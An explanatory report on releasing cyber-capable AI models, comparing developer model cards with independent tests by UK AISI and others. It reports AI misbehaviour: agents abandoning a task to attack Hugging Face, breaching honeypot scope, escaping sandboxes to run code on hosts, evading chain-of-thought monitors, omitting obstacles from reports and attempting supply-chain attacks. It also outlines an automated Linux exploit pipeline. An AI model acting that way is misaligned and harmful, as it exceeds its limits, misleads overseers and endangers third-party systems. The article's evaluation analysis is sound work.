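# Releasing cyber-capable AI models without independent pre-deployment testing: model cards, norms and accountability

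## What model cards, outside testers and cyber-capable models are

A model card is a document that an AI developer publishes with a model. It reports what the model can do, how the developer tested it for dangerous abilities, and which safeguards limit its use. OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American developers, call theirs system cards. Most of the test results in a card come from the developer's own staff. Some developers also let outsiders examine a model before release. One such outside tester is the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the government body that tests the most advanced models. Outside testing depends largely on voluntary promises, and developers sometimes skip it.

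The lack of independent testing before release matters most when a model is cyber-capable, meaning it can give real help with finding and exploiting software flaws or attacking networks. If a developer underestimates such a model's abilities, the organisations whose systems are attacked suffer the losses, even though they had no part in the tests.

### From a two-page record to the system card

In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed a one- to two-page record to accompany every released model. They presented the paper at a conference on fairness and accountability in January 2019. Their card had nine sections, including basic details, intended use, test data, results and caveats. They were concerned that models make more errors for some groups than for others. Commercial face recognition, for example, failed disproportionately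 on darker-skinned women, and buyers could not have learned this from the documentation. Each card would therefore break results down by race, sex, age and combinations of these. The two sample cards covered models that detect smiling faces and toxic comments.

This design had no separate section for dangerous abilities. The closest was a list of unsuitable uses, which Mitchell and colleagues compared to warning labels on food and toys. The suggested contents also did not include who had run the tests, and they wrote that a card need not disclose proprietary training techniques.

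OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, published in March 2023, shifted the format's focus to the model's dangers. In a paper for the UK's AI Safety Summit later that year, OpenAI explained that outside red-teamers (experts who attack a system to find its weaknesses) had tested GPT-4 before its release for increased cyber risk, self-replication, risks from giving the model tools, and help with nuclear, radiological, biological or chemical weapons. The 2024 cards for GPT-4o and o1-preview contained both the results of outside red-teaming and OpenAI's evaluations under its safety framework (a developer's published policy on which levels of ability call for which safeguards).

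By 2026 the model card for a leading model had become a long technical report. OpenAI's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), lists what the company intends to publish for a major release: the scope of testing, the results for each category of severe risk, and the reasoning behind the decision to deploy. For models above the framework's "High" level, OpenAI also intends to publish information on safeguards. It may redact or summarise any of this to protect intellectual property or safety. Model cards began as notices to users but are now the main public evidence for safety decisions, and the companies that make those decisions write the cards.

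### Who the outside testers are

An outside tester is an organization outside the developer's control that tests the model itself. Some are government institutes, such as UK AISI and its American counterpart in the Commerce Department. The American institute began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and in autumn 2026 became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Others are non-profits, such as METR in California, which measures how long and difficult a task AI systems can complete on their own. Still others are commercial firms, such as the security company Irregular, which tests models' hacking ability for developers.

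A test of a model is narrower than an audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, based on deep access to non-public information. Such an auditor would look at how the company uses its models internally, protects them from theft and makes safety decisions. A tester who measures how well one model breaks into a network learns little about these practices.

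Tests of the same model can measure different things. In July 2025 CAISI looked for vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a product that acts on a user's behalf, and OpenAI described the work as red-teaming the security of its systems. This kind of test helps establish whether an attacker could subvert the product, but it doesn't measure how much the underlying model could help someone attack a third party, which is the ability that matters for a cyber-capable model.

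Before release, only the developer has the model, so outsiders test it under individual contracts. The public rarely sees the terms of these contracts, and the developer can influence the timing, scope and publication of the testing. Once the model is on sale, anyone can buy access and examine it. Brundage and colleagues note that most third-party assessments rely on public information and public products.

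### The bare model and the model as sold

Developers sell models with safeguards. They train the model to refuse certain requests, add classifiers (smaller programs that screen requests and answers), monitor accounts and restrict who may use the most dangerous functions. A tester can examine the model with these safeguards on, as it is sold, or with them off.

If a tester asks the model as sold to write an attack program and gets nothing useful, the model may lack the skill, or its safeguards may have held. Testing the model without safeguards would settle which. But if the bare model writes the program, the tester still does not know whether an ordinary customer could obtain it. In *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, describes developers testing before they add any safeguards, again afterwards,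 and once more as close to release as possible, because late training can change what a model can do.

OpenAI runs its own capability tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds. It uses the model's highest settings and the best available scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and lets it work through a task in steps. If OpenAI plans to publish the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), it may also train the model further as part of the test, since an attacker could do the same. Trying to get a model's best performance in these ways is called elicitation. OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on the model's capability because better tools may later draw out more.

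Government testers, too, often receive models from developers with safeguards reduced or removed, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 announcement from NIST, the American standards agency that houses CAISI.

The tests take a few standard forms. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the model must solve a contained security puzzle, such as breaking into one machine to retrieve a hidden string. In a cyber range, it must carry out an attack of many steps across a simulated network. Benchmarks are fixed sets of questions or tasks that allow quick comparison between models. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that these tests have weaknesses. The solutions to public puzzles may be in a model's training data, and ranges may lack the human defenders that a real intruder would face. Developers also give their models different tools, which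 makes scores hard to compare across companies.

### When a model counts as dangerous

A capability threshold is a level of ability, named in a safety framework, at which the developer promises to act. OpenAI has two for cybersecurity.

OpenAI classes a model as "High" if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations. A model can do this by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. OpenAI must have safeguards for such a model before releasing it.

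"Critical" also has two conditions, and a model needs to meet only one. The first is that, with tools but without human intervention, the model can find flaws unknown to the software's maker and build working attack programs for them, called zero-day exploits, "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems". The second is that, given only a high-level goal, the model can devise a new kind of attack on a well-defended target and carry it out from start to finish. OpenAI is concerned that a single actor could break into military or industrial systems, or into OpenAI's own. At this level, the duty to have safeguards begins during development, whether or not the company plans to sell the model, and the 2025 framework calls for a halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards.

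For more than a year after OpenAI adopted these definitions, none of its models met the "Critical" one. On 7 August 2026, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that level for a forthcoming model called Astra. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. Astra then became the first OpenAI model in the category, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI’s Astra Becomes First Model to Cross Critical Cybersecurity Threshold*. The definitions may change, since *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported the same month that the company was revising the framework.

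Other developers set different thresholds. In the Frontier Model Forum's comparison, accurate to January 2026, Meta's first threshold is the automated takeover of a fully patched corporate network. Amazon asks whether a model would enable a moderately skilled person to discover valuable new vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation. Google DeepMind's threshold depends on whether a model gives an attacker "sufficient uplift", meaning added help, and the Forum concedes that qualifiers such as "significant" leave developers to exercise judgement. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group weighs the test results and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides. Whether a model counts as "cyber-capable" therefore depends partly on its developer's own judgement, which is a good reason to want an independent assessment as well.

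Cyber capability is dual-use, meaning that the same skill serves attack and defence, so developers do not simply train it away. A defender has to find a flaw before fixing it, and a working exploit proves that the flaw is real and urgent, but an attacker can use the same exploit to break into the system. One example of a dual-use model is GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI released in November 2026 with a "Critical" rating and offers only to vetted customers. According to OpenAI, as reported in NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating*, its researchers used the model to find 81 unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser, and Mozilla has begun to release fixes. The model also helped to build working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. The safety of such a tool depends heavily on who has access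 and how well the limits hold, neither of which can be measured by testing the model alone.

### How outside testing became an expectation

The first broad promise came in July 2023, when seven companies made voluntary commitments at the White House. The White House fact sheet, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, explicitly says the companies would carry out internal and external security testing before release, partly through independent experts. The commitments themselves, which OpenAI published, include internal and external red-teaming, with cyber among the areas to cover.

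The commitments were narrower than the fact sheet suggests. Where they mention particular models, they apply only to those more powerful overall than "the current industry frontier", a frontier that includes GPT-4 and Claude 2. If "current" means July 2023, the pledge covers almost any leading model of 2026, but if the frontier moves with the market, it excludes a model slightly behind the best one on sale, however well that model can hack. A second group of companies signed in September 2023, and their text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), sets the threshold at the signatory's own most advanced model. Both groups intended their commitments to last until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force.

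At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, the emphasis moved from testing to published policy. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments called on companies to develop and deploy their models safely, share information about how they reduce risk and, according to OpenAI's summary, publish safety frameworks. The Frontier Model Forum lists the core components of a framework in line with these commitments: identify the main risks, set thresholds, assess the model against them, and add safeguards when it crosses one. The list does not require outside testing, so much depends on what each company writes into its own framework.

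OpenAI's promise of outside testing is conditional. If it judges that a release warrants deeper testing of the model's abilities, it will work with third parties "when available and feasible". Its condition for outside tests of safeguards is that high-quality testing is available. A company could release a "High" model with no outside test and still meet these terms.

The testing agreements with governments are more concrete. The American centre announced its first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, and MeriTalk reports that it has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. In May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements let the government evaluate models before and after release, sometimes in classified settings. By then, according to NIST, the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still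 unreleased. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* describes the expansion as a sharp change for an administration that had put rapid innovation first.

But NIST's announcement describes what the agreements "enable" and mentions no duty on a company to submit every model, wait for the result before release, or let the centre publish its findings. The 2023 White House fact sheet, the oldest of these texts, comes closest to a plain promise of outside testing before release.

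Even so, companies now present outside testing as part of responsible conduct. When OpenAI raised the alarm about Astra, it said that, among other steps, it would have government agencies and "select AI safety organizations" test the model. But John Strand, who owns Black Hills Information Security, told Infosecurity Magazine in *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns* that the companies had repeatedly shown that outsiders cannot rely on them to do the right thing unprompted. In the same article, Nick Mo of Ridge Security Technology doubted that restraint by one company achieves much, since attackers can already use openly available models with similar abilities.

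### Five meanings of "released without independent testing"

Strictly speaking, pre-deployment testing finishes before anyone outside the company can use the model. A critic who complains that a developer released a model without it may mean any of five things.

- No outsider tested the model at all. Every result in the card is then the developer's own, and nobody else has checked whether its elicitation was thorough or its reading of the threshold fair.
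- One of the usual testers was absent. UK AISI might have examined a company's earlier models and not this one, while a commercial firm did. How much the public loses depends on what the missing tester would have added, for example a cyber range that no one else runs.
- The outsiders tested a different version. They may have had an earlier snapshot, or the model as sold when the open question was about the bare model. OpenAI's framework allows a related shortcut: a model that the company derives from one below "High" will ordinarily need no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to suspect a significant gain in ability.
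- The test finished only after release. Its findings can still lead the developer to tighten safeguards or withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but they came too late to inform the decision to release. If the developer has published the weights, it cannot recall the copies.
- The test took place and its results stayed secret. There can be sound reasons for this, since a detailed account of how a model breaks into systems would help attackers. It has also become more common in the United States. The American centre has stopped publishing its research, according to an Associated Press report of November 2026 that appeared as La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, and in August members of Congress began to ask why. The developer and the government may know exactly what the tester found. For everyone else, unless the developer at least names the tester in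 the card, a secret test looks the same as no test.

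## What developers report about cyber capability in their own model cards

A developer runs dozens of tests on a new model and publishes a single judgement, such as "High" or "Critical". To evaluate that judgement, readers need to know what each test measured, how many tries the model had, and how the developer weighed the results against its threshold. OpenAI's cards from late 2026 contain far more of this information than the shortest cards of 2025, but an outsider can still recalculate very few of the results.

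### What each kind of test measures

Capture-the-flag puzzles are the easiest test to score because the model either retrieves the hidden string or doesn't. The share of puzzles OpenAI's models solved rose from 27% with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*. At that pace, models soon solve nearly every puzzle in a set, and it can no longer be used to tell which model is better. Puzzles are also guaranteed to have a solution, unlike real targets.

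Exploit-writing benchmarks are closer to real attacks. OpenAI describes one, ExploitGym, in a post about Daybreak, its programme for giving vetted security workers access to less restricted models. The tester gives the model a known vulnerability in a controlled environment, and the model has to build an exploit that can run arbitrary code on the target. Because the tester supplies the vulnerability, the score doesn't measure whether the model could have found it.

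OpenAI separately measures how well a model finds software flaws. In a black-box test, the model attacks software without seeing the source code, and the tester records its recall, the share of existing flaws it finds. Recall ignores false alarms, so a model that reported every possible flaw would score perfectly. Readers therefore also need the model's precision, the share of reported flaws that are real.

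These choices strongly affect the headline number. GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI's restricted security model, scored 48.5% on ExploitGym. Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?* gives two more results for the model. It completed 95% of tasks on RemoteExploitBench, whose targets include business software such as GitLab and Jenkins, and its black-box recall was 40.3%. A company could truthfully describe this model as succeeding almost every time or less than half the time, depending on which test it put first.

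Cyber ranges also require a model to chain many steps together. Testers can score a range by the number of steps completed or, much more strictly, by the share of runs in which the model reached the end. Starting conditions affect both scores. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that UK AISI found a setup error on its hardest range had given two OpenAI models more access at the start than intended.

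In expert probing, specialists work with the model on problems they know well and judge, without a fixed score, how much it helped or how far it got alone. OpenAI tested its protections this way with Dragos, an industrial security firm, in a controlled lab. The tests progressed from mapping a network to extracting sensitive data and operating devices without authorisation. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) quotes Rob T. Lee of Dragos as saying that the model, given almost no information about a mock power plant, found two unknown flaws in software that manages data from protective relays. Expert probing can reveal abilities that no benchmark covers, but another team would struggle to repeat it or compare the results with those from a different model.

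A model's configuration can also change the result. In the Daybreak post, OpenAI shows how four configurations handled a request for a Mac program that bypasses password prompts and decrypts Chrome cookies. GPT-5.6 Cyber, at the most permissive access level, began to explain how. Its predecessor refused at the same level, and the general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused under both its ordinary safeguards and the looser settings for defenders. Scores reported without the configuration could reflect skill, willingness to comply, or both.

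### How the number of attempts changes a score

Suppose a model has a 30% chance of breaking into a test machine on any one attempt. If the attempts are independent, the chance that it fails all ten of ten attempts is 0.7^10, or about 2.8%, so the chance of at least one success is about 97%. With five attempts, it is about 83%. A developer could therefore truthfully report 30%, 83% or 97% in its card for the same model.

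This result depends heavily on the assumption of independence. Suppose a model averages 30% on a benchmark of 100 puzzles. It might have a 30% chance of solving each puzzle, in which case ten attempts would raise its score to about 97%. Or it might solve the same 30 puzzles every time and never solve the other 70, in which case ten attempts would leave its score at 30%. Real models usually fall somewhere between these extremes, so a reader cannot work out the ten-attempt score from the one-attempt average alone. The model card would have to include both scores or the results for each puzzle.

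Whether the one-attempt or the ten-attempt score is more relevant depends on the attack. Someone searching for flaws in a copy of a program on their own computer can try hundreds of times, see at once when an exploit works and discard the failures. The relevant figures for this attacker are the chance of at least one success and the total cost of the attempts, so a card that gives only the one-attempt score understates the danger. An intruder inside a company's network may have only one try, because a failure can set off an alarm, and here the ten-attempt score overstates the danger.

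### From scores to a threshold

OpenAI's definition of "Critical" sets no threshold score, so the company has to judge whether its test results demonstrate the abilities in the definition. It reasoned in opposite directions about its two most recent generations of models.

In the GPT-5.6 model card, OpenAI treated all three models in the family as "High" in cybersecurity. It judged none "Critical" because the two stronger models, Sol and Terra, could find vulnerabilities and pieces of exploits but could not, in testing, carry out complete attacks on well-defended targets by themselves. The strength of this evidence depends on how hard the testers tried to make the models succeed, including the number of attempts, the tools and the computing budget. A reader who knows only that the models failed can't tell whether they would have failed again with ten times the budget.

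OpenAI based its assessment of Astra on the model's successes. In August it announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level, a conclusion it had drawn only the night before from expert assessments and a few days of internal evaluations. To say this, OpenAI needed only to find that the evidence no longer supported a confident denial, without showing that the model could break into many hardened systems. This allowed the company to tighten security before it had finished testing.

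By the release on 3 September, the claim had become firmer. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stated outright that Astra met the threshold, meaning that with suitable tools it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without step-by-step human help. A claim that a model has such a capability is easier to defend than a claim that it lacks one, since a single working exploit proves that the model can write it. How many systems count as "many" and how hardened they were are still matters of judgement.

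The ExploitGym results allow a rough guess at where OpenAI drew the line between "High" and "Critical". GPT-5.6 Cyber, rated "High", scored 32.1%, while Astra, rated "Critical", scored 42.4%, according to Enter.co's *GPT-6 Cyber*. But OpenAI has not said that any score between the two is the boundary, and a model could be good at writing exploits for known flaws but poor at finding new ones.

### The GPT-6.2 Astra card

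OpenAI published the card for GPT-6.2 Astra and a companion model, GPT-6.2 Sol, on 17 November 2026. The cybersecurity part of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate sections for the evaluations that informed the "Critical" assessment and for "additional informational assessments". This division lets readers see which tests OpenAI relied on for its decision and object if an alarming result appears only among the additional assessments.

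OpenAI rated both models "Critical" and called them its most capable releases for cybersecurity tasks. Because "Critical" is its highest level, the rating doesn't show how much more capable the new model is than Astra. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews system cards in his newsletter, thezvi, makes this point and suggests that a further level may be necessary. He found the tests hard to interpret and read them as showing a moderate gain. The card also includes outside evaluations by UK AISI and Irregular, and Irregular found no improvement over the earlier Astra.

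This is a weakness in the design of thresholds as much as in the card. A threshold helps decide when a company must act, but once a model has crossed the highest one, readers have to rely on individual scores, which are comparable only if OpenAI ran the same tests with the same budget on both models.

Several of the card's findings are unflattering. OpenAI reports that the new models were more likely than Astra to leave out known obstacles when describing their work. GPT-6.2 Astra was also better in some tests at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it answers. OpenAI found that the models' resistance to jailbreaks (prompts meant to bypass a model's refusals) had declined, and it adjusted their refusal boundaries for high-risk requests. Mowshowitz credits OpenAI for reporting plainly, but he wants developers to investigate more closely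 why some scores fall.

For a cyber-capable model, the findings about monitors and jailbreaks may be more important than small differences in benchmark scores. OpenAI's case for releasing a "Critical" model depends on its safeguards working, including monitoring. At launch, the company planned to offer the version with reduced cybersecurity refusals only to a small group of customers it had approved separately. Other customers can confirm that the ordinary version refuses a given request, but not how the restricted version behaves or how often the monitors miss something.

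OpenAI also keeps a change log, so readers can follow changes to a card after publication. The log records two substantial additions to the card for the original Astra within a month of its release (OpenAI, 2026). On 22 September, OpenAI noted that it had updated some of its alignment evaluations (tests of whether the model behaves as its developers intend) and added Astra's results on the new versions. On 29 September, it added an appendix about "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. Because cards change, anyone who cites one should give the date they read it, particularly as Mowshowitz noticed OpenAI changing the wording of one GPT-6.2 passage on launch day.

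### GPT-6 Cyber and the Linux exploits

Much of the public evidence about GPT-6 Cyber comes from two company posts from early November 2026, both named in Mynavi News' *OpenAI、新型サイバーAI「GPT-6 Cyber」公開 Linuxの脆弱性1724件を発見* (2026). "GPT-6 Cyber: Advancing the frontier of aligned cybersecurity agents" introduced the model and its benchmark results. "A thousand fewer paths to root" described an automated search for flaws in the Linux kernel.

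OpenAI claimed a "51% relative improvement" on ExploitGym for GPT-6 Cyber, in an announcement quoted by ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel*. That matches the rise in score from 32.1% to 48.5%, a gain of 16.4 percentage points, which cut failures by about a quarter. But GPT-6 Cyber is a specially trained version of Astra, which scored 42.4%, so the gain over Astra is only about six points. Some of that gain could reflect fewer refusals, although OpenAI said GPT-6 Cyber also did better on most of the tasks that Astra had attempted without refusing.

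The Linux search is more impressive, and it took place on real software. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) describes the procedure. One group of AI agents picked out the security-relevant parts of the kernel that ordinary users can reach, about 7% of the code. A second group read that code for 12 hours and listed possible flaws. Other agents then spent 30 hours trying to trigger each flaw in an isolated virtual machine, and another group tried to turn the most promising flaws into attacks on a machine with standard protections on. The models also wrote patches, and human researchers reviewed the results.

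| Stage of the Linux search | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by reading the code | 2,308 |
| Flaws the agents could reproduce | 1,724 |
| Working exploits that gave full control of the machine | 1,169 |
| Distinct flaws behind those exploits | 948 |
| Distinct flaws that were previously unknown | 588 |

The count of 588, from International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*, is the best measure of discovery in the table. The other 360 exploitable flaws were already known to someone, and building exploits for them took a different skill from finding them.

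All 948 are local privilege escalation flaws, which let an attacker who already has an ordinary account on a machine gain root access, meaning full administrative control. They do not let a stranger break in from the internet, but intruders who gain limited access usually want to expand it. The exploits cost $1,213,430 in API credits, or about $1,280 each.

In an early run, OpenAI's agents claimed 200 successful exploits, but human reviewers found that 20 of them had gained root access through a different flaw from the assigned one. OpenAI then tightened the rules and added an independent check that each exploit used the correct flaw. This kind of detail belongs in every model card, because most readers would otherwise assume that all 200 exploits had used the assigned flaw.

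Outsiders can check part of this work. Linux is developed in public, and its maintainers decide whether a reported flaw is real and whether a patch is good enough. When OpenAI's ten-day analysis ended, the maintainers had patched 61 of the privilege escalation flaws, prepared fixes for 43 more and received or publicly discussed reports on another 299. Similarly, Mozilla itself classified the 81 Firefox flaws as high severity. Few benchmark scores are confirmed in this way by someone with no stake in the model's reputation.

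Readers cannot check other parts. In a sample of 166 exploits, OpenAI counted ten techniques that its researchers had never seen, and outside kernel experts told the company that the techniques were new to them too. OpenAI withheld the details for safety reasons, which is sensible but leaves the public with the company's account of what the experts said. The comparison with an older model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, is also hard to judge. The older model developed 24 such exploits, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel*, but readers can learn little about the models from the increase from 24 to 948 unless both had a similar budget, similar tools and the same code to search.

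### What a rate of 0.07% means

OpenAI also tested whether GPT-6 Cyber stays within its assignment. In the ExploitGym Honeypot test, the model works on a difficult exploit while able to reach a service outside its permitted scope. It fails if it attacks that service. The idea came from the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents abandoned their task during a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

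When OpenAI left out the safety instructions, the older GPT-5.6 Cyber broke the limits in 5.51% of the runs it graded, while GPT-6 Cyber did so in only 0.07%. That difference would be hard to explain by chance if the tests were reasonably large. With the instructions that customers' versions receive, GPT-6 Cyber stayed in bounds every time.

OpenAI must have graded at least 1,334 runs to report the lower rate, because a single failure in fewer runs would round to 0.08% or more. One failure in 1,400 runs and ten in 14,000 would both be published as 0.07%, but the usual 95% confidence interval for the true rate would be about one in 55,000 to one in 250 with 1,400 runs, and one in 2,900 to one in 760 with 14,000. The press coverage repeats the rate but not the number of runs, which readers need to judge whether GPT-6 Cyber is reliably cautious or the low rate was luck.

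The perfect score with safety instructions has the same limitation, because a model with a true failure rate of about one in 470 could still complete 1,400 runs without failing. Testers also learn less from 1,400 runs of the same few puzzles than from 1,400 different puzzles.

At a breach rate of 0.07%, the chance of at least one breach in 1,000 runs is about 50%, and Daybreak customers may run the model many thousands of times. The rate may be lower in their ordinary work than in a honeypot designed to elicit breaches. But it could be higher if the model recognises the honeypot as a test and behaves better there. Fouad Matin, OpenAI's head of cyber preparedness, acknowledged that this kind of awareness remains a concern.

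### xAI's short cards

OpenAI's recent cards contain a lot of information. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the assessment against the safety framework starts on page 71, according to the contents list. Earlier sections cover jailbreaks, hostile instructions hidden in web pages and files, the honeypot test, the model's willingness to obey restrictions, and outside evaluations by UK AISI and Apollo Research.

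xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, took a very different approach in 2025. Its card for Grok 4, dated August 2025, appeared several weeks after the model and ran to only a few pages. It reported cyber ability mainly through two public tests. One was WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, and the other was CyBench, a collection of 40 capture-the-flag puzzles. Public tests have the advantage that anyone with access to the model can repeat them. But a multiple-choice exam measures what a model knows about hacking, and a short set of published puzzles says little about how it would fare against a defended network.

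A short model card limits what readers can question. If the developer reports only a final score, readers cannot examine whether the tools were adequate or whether failures came from refusals. A longer card is not necessarily better, because readers can easily miss its worst finding.

### Studies that compare developers

Several groups have tried to compare developers' disclosures systematically. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI scored twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria. The criteria come from risk management in safety-critical industries and cover how a company identifies, analyses, treats and governs risk. The companies scored between 8% and 35%. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve frameworks would have scored only 52%. Almost none of the companies had set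 a numerical limit on the risk they would accept or a capability level at which they would pause development.

These scores are based on written policies, so a company with excellent testers would still score badly if its framework were vague, and a company could ignore an excellent framework without losing points. The overall percentage also combines outside testing with dozens of other practices, so it doesn't show how well a company does on outside testing.

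The Foundation Model Transparency Index, produced by researchers at Stanford and other universities, covers disclosure more broadly. Its 2025 edition scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, and the average fell to 40 out of 100, from 58 a year earlier. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14. Part of the fall may be due to new indicators and newly included companies. The index gives credit for openness about training data, computing power and the use of models as well as about risk, and a company can be very open about a model that poses little danger, so a high score like IBM's is not a measure of cyber safety.

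The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stronger limits on AI development, publishes an AI Safety Index with letter grades. For the December 2025 edition, eight outside experts graded eight companies on evidence covering 35 indicators in six areas. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The other five, including xAI and Meta, received grades in the D range. The risk assessment area covers outside testing before release, a company's own tests, and its rewards for people who report flaws. The grades reflect the judgement of a small panel that an advocacy group selected, but the index publishes the evidence so that readers can disagree.

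These three studies are good evidence of which developers disclose more, and they can put pressure on companies that disclose little. But none of them reran a cyber test, so they cannot establish whether a "High" or "Critical" rating is correct. A developer that published an inaccurate exploit-writing score in a detailed, well-organised card would probably do better in them than one that published an accurate score in a page and a half.

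### The case for self-reporting

Developers have advantages as testers of their own models, most obviously that they can test throughout development. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal use and external release, and requires a safety review before the model moves from one stage to the next. An outsider who receives a nearly finished model for a short period cannot observe how its abilities developed during training or stop the work at an early stage. OpenAI says it has paused internal training and held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

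A developer can also run tests that few companies would let outsiders attempt. OpenAI continuously has teams of its strongest models try to break out of its research systems and reach the live internet. Help Net Security reported that in one exercise, agents using GPT-6 Cyber and other models combined several vulnerabilities to escape their isolated environments and run code on the host computers. OpenAI then patched the software and tightened its network restrictions. Outside testing can also be expensive. Repeating the Linux search once would have cost a group paying customer prices about $1.2 million.

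A model's developers know which tools and settings bring out its best performance. A tester without that knowledge may conclude that a dangerous model is harmless. Developers have the skill to avoid this mistake but may lack the incentive, because a lower rating means fewer safeguards and an easier launch.

The strongest evidence that self-reporting can be honest is that companies sometimes publish findings against their own interest. In the GPT-6.2 card, for example, OpenAI published results on jailbreaks and monitors that give customers and regulators a reason to hesitate. The card for the first Astra also described outside evaluations in which the model attempted simulated attacks on the maintainers of open-source software. The launch announcement left these findings out, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. Socket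 sells security software and has its own reasons to draw attention to such attacks, but its comparison shows that OpenAI was more candid in the long technical card than in the announcement, which is what most people would read.

A "Critical" rating is more ambiguous. It obliges OpenAI to add safeguards and invites scrutiny, so reporting one seems to go against the company's interest. But it also advertises a product aimed at security professionals, because customers looking for flaws will want the model that finds the most. TechRadar thought the Linux report read like "guerilla marketing" for a model the report didn't name. When a developer says that its security model is extremely good at hacking, the claim serves both its commercial interest and its duty to warn. Its claims about the model's restraint and the strength of its safeguards deserve more suspicion, because favourable results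 there help sales and also remove an argument against release.

OpenAI has internal checks on such claims. Its Safety Advisory Group may review the decisions at each stage, and a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. Both can catch a careless interpretation of a test. But they belong to the same organisation as the people who want to release the model, and they work from evidence that its staff have largely chosen and produced.

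## What outside testers found when they tested the same models

Outside testers have evaluated several of the models that developers rated as dangerous. They have mostly agreed with the developers about how well the models can hack, though one firm found less hacking ability than the developer did. Testers and developers disagree most sharply about whether a model stays within the task it was given.

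### Completing an attack from start to finish

UK AISI has tested many models on The Last Ones, a cyber range that simulates a company network. Taking full control of the network requires 32 steps, which UK AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports ten attempts by Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. It was the first model to complete all 32 steps, doing so in three attempts, and it averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

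Each attempt had a budget of 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. The post gives the budgets and the number of attempts, but not which of Anthropic's safeguards were on. The model also failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system. It got stuck in the office part of the network, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment.

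According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, Anthropic thought Mythos so dangerous that the company launched an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure critical software. Sceptics replied that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos on a range of cyber benchmarks and had caused no catastrophe.

UK AISI's findings fall between these positions. It called Mythos Preview a step up in a field that was already improving quickly, and concluded that the model could at least attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access. It could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that GPT-5.5 then became the second model to complete one of the institute's cyber ranges. This supports the sceptics' view that Mythos Preview was not unique. Their argument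 that no catastrophe has occurred is weaker, because safeguards may have prevented attacks that a model could have carried out without them.

UK AISI published these results after the announcement but while Anthropic was still withholding the model from general release. In May, the institute tested a newer version, which finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). It also finished Cooling Tower in three of ten. No model had completed that range before (The Decoder, *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*).

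In July, UK AISI and CAISI used the same range in a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. UK AISI reported that K3 trailed the leading closed American models in cyber capability. *Kimi K3 Assisted Offensive Cyber Ops 'Without Pushback'* (Callahan, 2026) gives more detailed figures, but it comes from a machine-written news site, and its figures still need to be checked against the assessment itself. According to the article, K3 finished one of ten attempts and reached step 17 on average, while American models averaged 28.5. The article also reports that K3 failed all 41 tasks that required running arbitrary code on a target, while the top American models completed 20 of them.

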